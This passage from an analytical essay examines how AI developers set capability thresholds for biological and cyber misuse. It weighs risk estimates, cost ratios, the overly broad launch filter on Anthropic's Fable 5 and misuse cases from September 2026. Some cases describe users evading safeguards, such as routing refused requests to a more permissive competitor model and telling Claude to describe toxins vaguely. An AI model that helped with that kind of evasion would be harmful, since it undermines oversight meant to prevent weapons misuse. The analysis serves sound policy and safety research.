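The 10-point gain accounts for only about a third of the sevenfold rise in risk. Multiplying the central estimates gives an annual chance of 0.16% today and 1.14% with AI, close to Righetti's simulated results. If only the STEM graduates' laboratory success changes, the chance is 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from his assumptions that the same AI would help the other two groups and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. The planning test adds nothing to the total because Righetti assumes that AI's help with practical obstacles roughly cancels out, since the people who now get that far would be less able than those who got there without AI.

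The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the harm from measured uplift. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. If everyone without a PhD became 1.42 times as likely to make the virus, the annual chance would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%. At 2.62 times, the top of their interval, it would be 0.23%. A fivefold gain would roughly double the risk, to 0.33%. These effects are modest because about three-quarters of today's estimated risk comes from PhDs, whom the trial did not test. The calculation also assumes that a gain on ordinary laboratory tasks carries over to the whole job, which nobody has shown.

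To derive a cut-off, a developer would work backwards from a tolerable level of harm. Righetti's estimates imply that each percentage-point increase in the share of STEM graduates who are capable adds about 0.03 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. If the developer would accept an extra 0.1 points a year, the risk would become too high at a gain of about 3 points in the trial. But Righetti's intervals extend roughly eightfold in each direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from less than half a point to about 25 points.

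A relative standard is more stable. A gain of about 5 points would double today's risk regardless of how likely a release is to spread or how many people it would kill, because those inputs affect the risk before and after the gain equally. But doubling a very small risk may not matter much.

### Criticisms of the estimate

Specialists have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to quantify the risk of terrorism. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions with similar models, and that experts surveyed in 2005 estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years.

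The weakest input is the number of people who would try to cause harm. Past cases suggest about 0.01 STEM graduates per million each year, while some survey answers were as high as 100. Righetti gave the survey less weight because he thought some answers were unreasonably high. He may be right, but multiplying this input for every group multiplies the final risk by the same factor, so his choice matters more than any trial result could.

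Outsiders also can't check his estimate of a 20% chance that a release would cause an epidemic, because it draws on private conversations whose details he withheld for security reasons. He breaks it down as roughly 40% × 50% × 80%, which is 16%. Rounding up to 20% makes the final risk estimate a quarter higher.

The published figures for practical obstacles are inconsistent. The main results use 26% for people without PhDs, the summary gives 33%, and the text describes an upward adjustment to 50%. The results tables also label the figure as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. Using 50% would raise the risk in the AI scenario from about 1.1% to 2%.

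The death figures are medians, but expected harm is a mean, which is much higher than the median when a few very bad possibilities dominate. The intervals suggest that the results are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. If so, the means are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year today and nearly 60,000 with AI.

Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates, and their overall medians were similar to Righetti's or somewhat lower. They had read his reasoning first, so their estimates support his less strongly than independent estimates would, as he acknowledges. The six subject experts also estimated a much smaller effect from AI, with their median for expected deaths rising only from 5,000 to 7,000.

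The exercise is still useful because a critic can change one input in the online version and see how much the answer changes, which isn't possible with a bare claim that uplift is "significant".

### How caution compounds

Choosing a cautious value for each of these uncertain inputs makes the final estimate far more cautious than any one of those values.

Suppose expected harm is the product of five independent lognormal inputs with equal spread, and the developer sets each at its 90th percentile, a value it thinks has a 10% chance of being too low. On a logarithmic scale, each input is then 1.28 standard deviations above its median, so their sum is 5 × 1.28 = 6.4 of those standard deviations above its own median. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 (about 2.24) times that of one input, because independent errors partly cancel. The product is therefore 6.4/2.24, or about 2.87,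 of its own standard deviations above its median. This is near the 99.8th percentile, so the chance of underestimating the harm is about one in 500 rather than the one in ten the developer intended.

If each of five inputs has a 90th percentile three times its median, multiplying those 90th percentiles gives 3⁵ = 243 times the median harm. The true 90th percentile of the product is only about 12 times the median, so the developer has overstated it about twentyfold, even though no single input looks extreme.

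Righetti's figures show the same effect. His upper estimates are an 8% annual chance of an attack, a 40% chance that it causes an epidemic, and 10 million deaths if it does. Their product is 320,000 expected deaths a year, but his simulation, which combines the full ranges, gives 35,000 at the same upper percentile.

The remedy is to give each input a realistic range, carry the ranges through the calculation, and add the margin once at the end. Murray and colleagues handle the ranges with Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random draws described earlier, which produces a distribution of total harm. The developer can then announce, for example, that it will act on the 90th percentile of the total, so a critic who thinks this is too cautious can dispute one number instead of five.

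The simulation must also account for inputs that tend to be wrong together. If the five logarithms had a correlation of 0.5, setting each input at its 90th percentile would put the product near its 95th percentile, rather than the 99.8th if they were independent. Several of Righetti's reviewers pointed out that people who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable in other ways too. He adjusted for this by judgement and left it to others to model the correlation formally.

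Optimistic assumptions also compound, so a developer that chose a mildly optimistic value for every input would get a total far below any reasonable estimate.

### A proposed cut-off for cyber

Anterola and colleagues look for minimum cut-offs that all developers could share. For cyber, they start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among ten kinds of attack, and estimate how many more attacks AI would enable and how many of those would succeed. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they then adjust the result for who can use it.

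| Who has access | Exposure compared with public access | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | 0.45–0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, the property damage at which California's SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic. The figures would fall below $1 billion only if safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

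Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exposure figures without measurements and fitted the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. The legal figure applies to a single incident, while theirs are annual totals made up mostly of many small crimes. They also count no benefit from defenders using AI. Even if defenders cancelled out all the additional low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain, so Anterola and colleagues still conclude that the harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion reference, though they don't claim this for vetted access.

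Their proposed cut-off depends on performance in a cyber range, not on these sums. The range is a simulated network on which the UK's AI Security Institute has had models attempt the 32-step company attack mentioned earlier. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. The test would use a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), the same supporting software and a number of attempts set in advance. The table gives the results that Anterola and colleagues collected, which run to April 2026.

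| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues argue that the first full completion marks a real change in ability and is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. It is easier to verify, but danger need not begin there. By their own estimate, a publicly available model that never completed the attack would still add about $50 billion of harm a year, mostly by helping low-skill criminals. If $1 billion were the right limit, a cut-off at the first full completion would be far too high. It makes more sense as a warning about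 skilled intrusion than as a limit on total cyber harm.

The statistical rule also fails in its purpose of preventing one lucky run from deciding the result. A model passes the cut-off when the lower end of an exact confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero, and a single success is always enough for that. How conservative the cut-off is therefore depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would pass about 10% of the time if testers ran it ten times, and 63% of the time if they ran it 100 times.

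A score of 0 out of 10 is consistent with a true completion rate of up to about 26%, so it does not show that a model is incapable, although Anterola and colleagues list such models as below 5%. A clearer rule would require the lower end of the interval for a model's completion rate to exceed a stated rate. If that rate were 5%, a model would need three completions in ten, so Mythos Preview would pass the cut-off and GPT-5.5 would not.

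The fixed budget makes results comparable, but it can understate what a model can do. Performance rose by up to 59% when testers increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with a larger token budget might therefore succeed with a model that scored zero in testing.

### Why biology gets no number

For biology, Anterola and colleagues found no test that still leaves room for models to improve, that the field has validated, and that covers the whole chain from planning to release. The VCT meets the first two conditions but mainly covers one stage. Models have no room left to improve on OpenAI's long written questions about biological threats. Anthropic's uplift trials with experts come closest to covering the whole chain, but only Anthropic runs them and others can't repeat them.

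Expert judgement could in principle fill the gap, but no published biology study combines probabilities for every stage of the chain with an explicit baseline and a method that developers across the field accept. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a cut-off would look like without proposing one for use. Experts would estimate a range for AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine the ranges. A model would cross the cut-off if its uplift to the whole chain exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as 2×, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The uplift would also have to come from the physical and hands-on stages that now hold attackers back.

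This design adds caution only once, at the end, and does not count gains on written tests that models have already mastered. The 2× figure is less well supported because it comes from Anthropic's expert trials rather than an estimate of harm. The reliance on physical barriers may also not stay justified, since Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation and AI design tools to weaken some of them. Experts would therefore have to repeat their estimates.

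Righetti gave a number and Anterola and colleagues were unwilling to, but he was answering a different question. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of eight may still help a government decide whether a risk deserves attention, but it can't serve as a minimum cut-off for every developer, because an auditor has to be able to measure that.

### Checking the estimates against events

Analysts can improve inaccurate cyber estimates by comparing them with breach reports, victim surveys and results from cyber ranges. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If no effect appears in the yearly figures, analysts know to review the model.

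Smaller predictions are harder to check. An additional $67.9 billion is about 14% of $500 billion, but the estimate of total cybercrime is uncertain by a factor of ten, so analysts would probably have to look for the effect in narrower categories, such as ransomware attacks on large companies.

A cyber range can expose errors sooner. Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance that an intrusion into a company network would succeed by multiplying stage-by-stage estimates from an expert study of ransomware, and got 8.4%. On the range, Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack 60% of the time. The researchers report this sevenfold gap as an unsolved problem. Part of the gap may arise because the expert study concerned a different kind of attack and because every run on the range starts from the same entry point. Even so, they could see the gap only because they had estimated the chance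 of success in two ways.

Incident data are still necessary because a range result doesn't measure the rate of real crime. Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reports required by the EU's AI Act and SB 53 will supply more of these data.

In biology, there is no record of sophisticated modern attacks from which to estimate how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, though, because even 50 years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against annual risks as small as Righetti's.

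Researchers can still test some of the inputs. Righetti expects uplift trials to improve estimates of laboratory success, and realistic tests of DNA suppliers' screening to improve estimates of practical obstacles. He is less hopeful about estimates of how many people would try, a question on which intelligence agencies may have evidence they can't share. Better trials could therefore show that a biological threshold rests on a wrong estimate of what people can do with a model, while leaving the estimate of annual deaths almost as uncertain as before.

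## When does caution cost more than it saves?

Developers have to set cut-offs even though estimates of harm are very uncertain. They need to judge only roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, such as whether it is ten or a thousand times as bad.

### The probability at which to act

Call the cost of a miss C_miss and the cost of a false alarm C_false, and let p be the chance that a model is dangerous. Releasing the model without added safeguards has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Adding them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The safeguards are worth adding when the cost of leaving them out is larger, which works out as

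p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. This is the 1/(1 + w) rule from the contrasting-groups example, with w equal to C_miss/C_false. At this ratio, a developer is right to act on a 2% chance, even though it will restrict 49 harmless models for every dangerous one. A long run of false alarms therefore doesn't show on its own that a cut-off is too conservative.

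C_miss is usually smaller than the total harm a dangerous model could do, because safeguards prevent only some of it. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and restrictions would do 1 unit of harm to legitimate users whether or not the model is dangerous. If the restrictions prevented all 100 units, they would be worth adding whenever the model had more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If attackers could get around them half the time, the figure would be 2%.

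A developer choosing between safeguards should weigh the added cost of each against the added harm it prevents. Suppose monitoring users costs 1 unit and prevents 50 units of harm if the danger is real, while blocking every biology question costs 20 and prevents 90. Monitoring is worthwhile above a 2% chance of danger. Blocking costs 19 units more than monitoring and prevents 40 more, so it is worthwhile only above 19/40, or about 48%. At a 10% chance of danger, the developer should monitor users without blocking biology questions. Someone who complains that the developer's threshold is too low may object only to the blocking.

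### The cost ratio behind a cut-off

Suppose 10% of 1,000 new models are dangerous. A low threshold flags 99% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones. A high threshold flags 90% and 20%, respectively.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 100 dangerous models | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms among 900 harmless models | 540 | 180 |

The low cut-off prevents nine misses and causes 360 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 40 times as bad as a false alarm. The decision rule gives the same answer, because nine of the 369 models that score between the two cut-offs are dangerous, or one in 41.

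Restricting all 1,000 models would prevent the last miss but add another 360 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 360 times as bad as a false alarm. Choosing the low cut-off therefore implies a ratio between 40 and 360, at least if these are the only options. A developer that thinks no harm to science could compare with a catastrophe should restrict every model and stop testing, because no test result could then justify a release. Since developers do test their models and clear some of them, they must have some ratio in mind, and outsiders can reasonably ask what it is.

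The ratio is easier to argue about in money. Righetti put the cost of the additional deaths in his main scenario at about $100 billion a year. If a miss cost that much, the low cut-off would make sense only if a false alarm cost less than $2.5 billion a year. His estimate could be about eight times too high or too low, so this limit could be anywhere from $0.3 billion to $20 billion. The cost of a false alarm affects the ratio just as much, but it seems to have received much less attention.

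The implied ratio also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1% of models were dangerous, the low cut-off would be better only if a miss were more than 440 times as bad as a false alarm. If half were dangerous, a ratio of 4.4 would be enough. The same cut-off could therefore be far too conservative for one generation of models and sensible for the next, even if everyone still judged the two errors the same way. A developer defending its cut-off has to defend its starting probability that a model is dangerous, as well as its estimates of how many dangerous and harmless models the test would flag.

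### Progress between tests

The part of the safety margin that allows for progress should be about g × (T + L), where g is the rate of progress per month, T is the number of months between tests and L is the number of months it takes to put safeguards in place.

A developer can reduce false alarms without adding risk by testing more often and preparing safeguards in advance. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company attack, Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in November 2025, and the best models of April 2026 completed 22, a gain of about 2.2 steps a month. Suppose danger begins at an average of 22 steps, roughly where models first completed the whole attack. A developer that tests every three months and needs another month to add safeguards should leave a margin of about 9 steps, which puts the cut-off at 13. Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps in February,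 would have exceeded the cut-off and been restricted. If the developer tested monthly and had its safeguards ready, it would need a margin of only about 2 steps. The cut-off would then be about 20, and Opus 4.6 would not have been restricted.

But this calculation uses a rate that nobody knew in November 2025. GPT-4o had averaged 1.7 steps in August 2024, so progress between those dates had been only about 0.6 steps a month. That figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o had a smaller token budget. A developer that expected the same pace to continue would have left a margin of 2.5 steps instead of 9. It would have cleared Opus 4.6 in February, and models would have reached the danger level two months later, before its next test. A developer should therefore allow for faster progress than it has seen, and state how much faster it assumes progress will be.

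A margin can also be expressed as time. On the invented benchmark from earlier, the whole margin was 25 points and scores rose by a little over 2 points a month, so restrictions would begin about 11 months before the danger did. If scores rose twice as fast, restrictions would begin about five and a half months early. Where capability keeps rising, a false alarm usually means that restrictions began too soon, and the total loss is the number of months early multiplied by what people lose each month.

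A developer that tests every model before release needs less of this margin. It still has to allow for people finding better ways to use a model after release, and for the time it takes to build good safeguards. A crude safeguard may be ready months before a precise one, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, passed these questions to a less capable model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. In its launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

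Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the decision. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biology tasks, and Anthropic's tests indicated that it could give a malicious user significant uplift. Much of biology is also dual-use (the same work can serve good or harmful ends). Developing a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting until Anthropic had trained its classifiers to tell such uses apart would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

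This is a good argument against delay, but it is less convincing against the other options. Biologists would have had to wait for Fable 5's help in either case, while everyone else, including programmers, got the model sooner. But Anthropic's earlier models had a narrower filter, aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons, and Anthropic could perhaps have used a filter closer to that one while giving approved researchers fuller access from the start. Whether this would have been safe depends on how much Fable 5 could help experts, because the narrower filter was not designed to limit that help.

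Users noticed the restrictions quickly. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* (2026), an anonymous biologist complained that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. In *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Constantin (2026) reported that harmless requests set off the filter and that some sessions stopped mid-task. These are anecdotes, but Anthropic's own account of the launch supports them.

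The biologist also argued that Anthropic had no empirical case that frontier models make mass murder easier than other technologies do, and that whoever claims a technology is unusually dangerous has to prove it. They also thought that progress in biology depends more on slow experiments than on reasoning. If that is right, Fable 5 is less likely to be dangerous, but blocking it would also sacrifice less, because the model couldn't speed up experiments for attackers or vaccine researchers. This argument therefore affects both sides of the cost ratio and may not change the ratio much.

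A more serious complaint is that Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The claim comes from Digital Trends' account of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

It isn't clear that Fable 5 was responsible. The CDC ended its hantavirus response on 24 June 2026 (AJMC, 2026), nearly two months after the outbreak. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days when the US government blocked foreign nationals from using it on 12 June over cybersecurity concerns (Newsday, 2026), and it did not return until around the end of the month. The researchers may well have been using an earlier model. A forum post from May, pell's *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, is weak evidence for this, since it describes Claude flagging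 such questions a month before Fable 5 was released. If an older model was involved, the narrower filter was already blocking legitimate work, and changing Fable 5's filter would not have helped the CDC.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifiers learn from, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifiers. In its own testing, this cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Fable 5 still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

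Most of the launch filter's blocks were therefore unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. They may still have been justified, because the value of blocking depends on stopping the rare request that would have led to harm. Suppose one in a million of the requests that Anthropic later allowed was dangerous. The launch filter was then worth having only if letting that request through would do more harm than wrongly blocking the other 999,999. It easily would if the request led to an epidemic, but most dangerous requests lead to nothing because the person gives up or fails at a later step.

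The 85% figure also doesn't include how many harmful requests get past each version. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally block harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figure for this. Wrong blocks can also drop because of a policy change as well as a better filter. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the next version of the model, reports 60% fewer wrong blocks in cybersecurity, partly because users are now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities with the model. The biology update probably also combined a policy change with a better filter, since Anthropic changed both the rules and the training.

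### Which complaint does the case support?

The Fable 5 case clearly supports only one of the three possible complaints about excessive caution, the one about the response. Anthropic fixed much of the problem without changing its capability threshold or its view of what Fable 5 could do. A filter that stopped people from asking about their blood tests would have been too broad even if the threshold had been exactly right.

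The case provides little evidence about whether Fable 5 passed a cut-off too early. Showing that would take an uplift trial, and complaints about blocked homework are not enough. Anthropic sounded more certain in August, when it wrote that its assessments "show that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift", than in September, when its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described the evidence on current models as uncertain and the safeguards as a precaution. The September description fits better with how Anthropic has explained its earlier decisions.

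The biologist's argument about slow experiments and the lack of clear uplift in the Active Site trial are both relevant to the complaint that the threshold covers abilities that aren't dangerous. But that trial tested novices using models from a year earlier, while Fable 5's remaining restrictions mostly concern what it could do for experts.

The narrower filter affects the cut-off indirectly. When safeguards interrupt fewer people, each false alarm does less harm, so the developer can justify acting on a smaller chance of danger. The harm probably falls by less than 85%, however, because the requests that remain blocked include the professional research where a capable model might do the most good.

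### The misuse cases of September 2026

In the September report, Anthropic described five recent cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. None involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such use is.

In two cases, safeguards limited the help people got. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models blocked such content, so the researcher used two weaker ones, which Anthropic estimated gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

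The classifiers largely did not block the other three. One customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, which researchers also do to develop vaccines. The remaining two researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and one of them told Claude to describe some of the substances vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic says its classifier worked as intended, because it targets known weapons and novices, while these were scientists working on new compounds.

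These three cases are not clear misses, because nobody knows whether the work was dangerous. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, and it chose caution because overlooking a real threat could do great damage. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

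The cases are better evidence about who wants to use these models. Several users made some effort to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request returned within days of a ban. This makes it harder to argue that a dangerous model would do no harm because nobody capable would seek it out. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey shows that the worry is widespread, though the 70% combines people who see a danger now with people who expect one later.

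The same cases also show that the benefit of one developer's caution depends on what other models people can use. The platform's operator had the software use a competitor's more permissive model for any request that Claude would refuse. If that model was nearly as good, Anthropic's block prevented little harm but hindered honest users of Claude just as much. The bird flu researcher had to use much weaker models, so the block achieved more in that case. C_miss therefore falls as comparable models with fewer safeguards become available.

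OpenAI made a different trade-off. According to Digital Trends, its executives were reluctant to have its models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the models. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that hundreds of users asked about making poisons or biological weapons, and that some got guides which OpenAI's employees thought high-school students could follow. A company that chooses fewer refusals should expect some answers like these, although asking a chatbot is far from carrying out an attack. Such a company needs a defensible cost ratio as much as Anthropic does.

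### When a miss can't be undone

A common and partly correct argument for caution is that an epidemic can't be reversed, whereas Anthropic could loosen its filter after two months. But the damage from an epidemic already belongs in C_miss, so a developer that has counted it there shouldn't lower the cut-off again on the grounds that the damage is permanent.

Whether a decision can be reversed also matters when better evidence is on the way. Suppose restrictions cause a loss of 1 unit a month and prevent all the harm from a dangerous model, which would otherwise cause an average loss of 30 units a month. The decision rule favours restrictions when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. The developer thinks the chance is 2%, but an uplift trial will determine within two months whether the model is dangerous. The table gives the expected loss from each choice over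 two years.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 14.4 |
| Offer the model online, and restrict it if the trial finds danger | 1.6 |
| Restrict the model, and lift the restrictions if the trial finds none | 2.4 |
| Restrict the model for the whole two years | 24 |

Publishing the weights is much worse than waiting for the trial, even though a 2% chance is below the simple rule's threshold for acting. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't add restrictions. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can still add restrictions after release, so releasing the model and waiting for the result is slightly better.

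Without a trial, the developer learns nothing by waiting. Restricting the model for two years then leads to a loss of 24, compared with 14.4 for releasing it, so release is better. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports restrictions only while someone is collecting evidence that could end them. It gives Anthropic weak support, because the company no longer runs its novice uplift trial on models that already get the safeguards.

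False alarms can also do permanent harm. A treatment that arrives a year late can't help the people who died that year, and if restrictions on a harmless model slow many research projects a little, the total harm could be large. These losses are harder to see than an attack, so they are easy to leave out of C_false.

### Vetted access

A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms without moving the cut-off by giving approved users fuller access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. For Fable 5.1, the company set up a biology access programme with the US government.

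Vetted access can change which cut-off is best. In the example with 1,000 models, a developer that thinks a miss does 30 times as much harm as a false alarm should choose the high cut-off, because 30 is below the break-even ratio of 40. Suppose vetted access removes 70% of the harm from each false alarm, but a tenth of the harm that safeguards used to prevent now comes through approved accounts. The ratio becomes 30 × 0.9/0.3 = 90, which is above 40, so the low cut-off is better. Vetting therefore lets a developer be more cautious about the public while restricting professionals less.

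Anthropic argues in the September report that vetting users is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities, since a classifier can't reliably tell what an expert intends. The toxin cases support the point about classifiers but are less reassuring about vetting. The people involved were working scientists, some with credible institutions and public funding, and a check on qualifications alone would have approved many of them. Righetti also estimates that people with laboratory biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of today's risk from lone attackers, so a programme that admits people for their expertise gives the most help to those who could do the most harm with it.

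Developers therefore need to check the institution and the project as well as the person, and keep enough records to notice misuse later. Anthropic calls for both. But keeping records reduces privacy, which matters to companies with unpublished research. To hide what its users were asking, the platform in the chikungunya case had used a service that retains no data. Anthropic nonetheless lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention until it can offer a new system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. That may be safe if Anthropic screens those customers well, but Anthropic then has to rely mostly on that screening.

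Vetting also burdens honest users. A large drug company can complete the paperwork, but a student, a small laboratory or a researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve may never get approval. If the programme reaches only a tenth of the people the filter blocks, most of the harm from false alarms remains. Developers could measure this by tracking how many applicants they approve, how long approval takes and how often the filter still blocks approved users. Public-health agencies such as the CDC are easy to verify, but they need approval before an outbreak begins, because if an application takes weeks, much of the emergency response could be over before it is approved.

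## What must be published for outsiders to check a threshold?

The developer that sets a threshold holds nearly all the evidence about whether it is too cautious. Outsiders can run public benchmarks on a released model, but they usually can't repeat an uplift trial on a version without safeguards or see what each member of an expert panel wrote. How much they can check depends on what the developer publishes and who it lets see the rest.

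### The STREAM standard

The STREAM reporting standard lists what a developer should publish about a chemical or biological benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They argue that detailed reports help outsiders guard against too much caution as well as too little. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. The table summarizes the criteria.

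| Subject | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the model ability that would matter |
| Test items | How many there are, their format and marking, and one example with an answer |
| Capability elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits on time or computing |
| Results | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and the effect of changing the conditions |
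| Expert baseline | Who the experts were, how the developer found them, their scores, time, tools and incentives |
| Cut-off | The scores that would rule the capability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, any disagreements and the time available to consider the results |

Details of the expert baseline help outsiders judge whether a threshold is too conservative. Experts who are short of time or have little reason to try will score below their real ability, so a threshold set at their average will be too low. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such a baseline can lead a developer to overstate the risk.

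Poor elicitation has the opposite effect. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests. If a developer counted refusals as wrong answers without mentioning them, readers would underestimate what a model knows.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks with a poor test and an unreasonable cut-off. Its grading criteria also cover only benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues give preliminary advice on uplift trials, such as explaining how the researchers chose the task. The lack of criteria for uplift trials is a serious gap for anyone judging whether a threshold is too cautious, because these trials supply the most relevant evidence. Epoch AI also noted that developers publish too little about tests other than benchmarks for readers to interpret them.

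### How model reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed available. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to one another, so they counted 23. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met any of the remaining seven.

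Each report scored much lower on its own. The Claude 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report never scored above 5 of 19. The o3 report scored 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another.

A missing detail can change what a score appears to mean. OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of the VCT, with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. SecureBio used the harder version it recommends, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would think the models were equally good. The expert average of about 22% comes from the harder version, so comparing it with o3's 59% would greatly exaggerate o3's lead over experts.

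Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that Gemini outperformed the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took the harder version of the VCT. Even so, with the expert scores available, readers could ask why Google DeepMind thought Gemini's results were compatible with its finding that the model lacked the dangerous capability.

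The seven criteria that no report met include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what finding would have changed the conclusion. Critics complained about the last of these in 2025. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons, but it did not explain which result would put a model over the threshold. On cyber, it wrote that its models did not do well enough on professional-level security puzzles to be dangerous. One of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not state what score would have been enough.

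These critics were worried about too little caution, but nobody can show that a developer restricted a model too early, either, if the developer never said which result would count as dangerous.

### What a reviewer of caution needs

A reviewer needs proof that the developer fixed the cut-off, the reason for it and the rule for combining tests before it saw the results. The combining rule is easy to overlook, but a developer that chose it afterwards could often justify either restricting a model or not, without changing any cut-offs. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each of which flags 5% of harmless models and 80% of dangerous ones. If one flag is enough to trigger safeguards, the developer will restrict about 40% of harmless models and miss almost no dangerous ones. If all ten tests must flag a model, it will restrict almost no harmless models but catch only about 11% of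 dangerous ones.

Reed and colleagues note that Anthropic published cut-offs for individual tests but did not directly state how it would combine the results. They suggest that a developer publish in advance a set of results that would indicate a higher risk. They don't ask for a rigid rule, because a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and it could still reinterpret the set as new information comes in. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five stated conditions hold.

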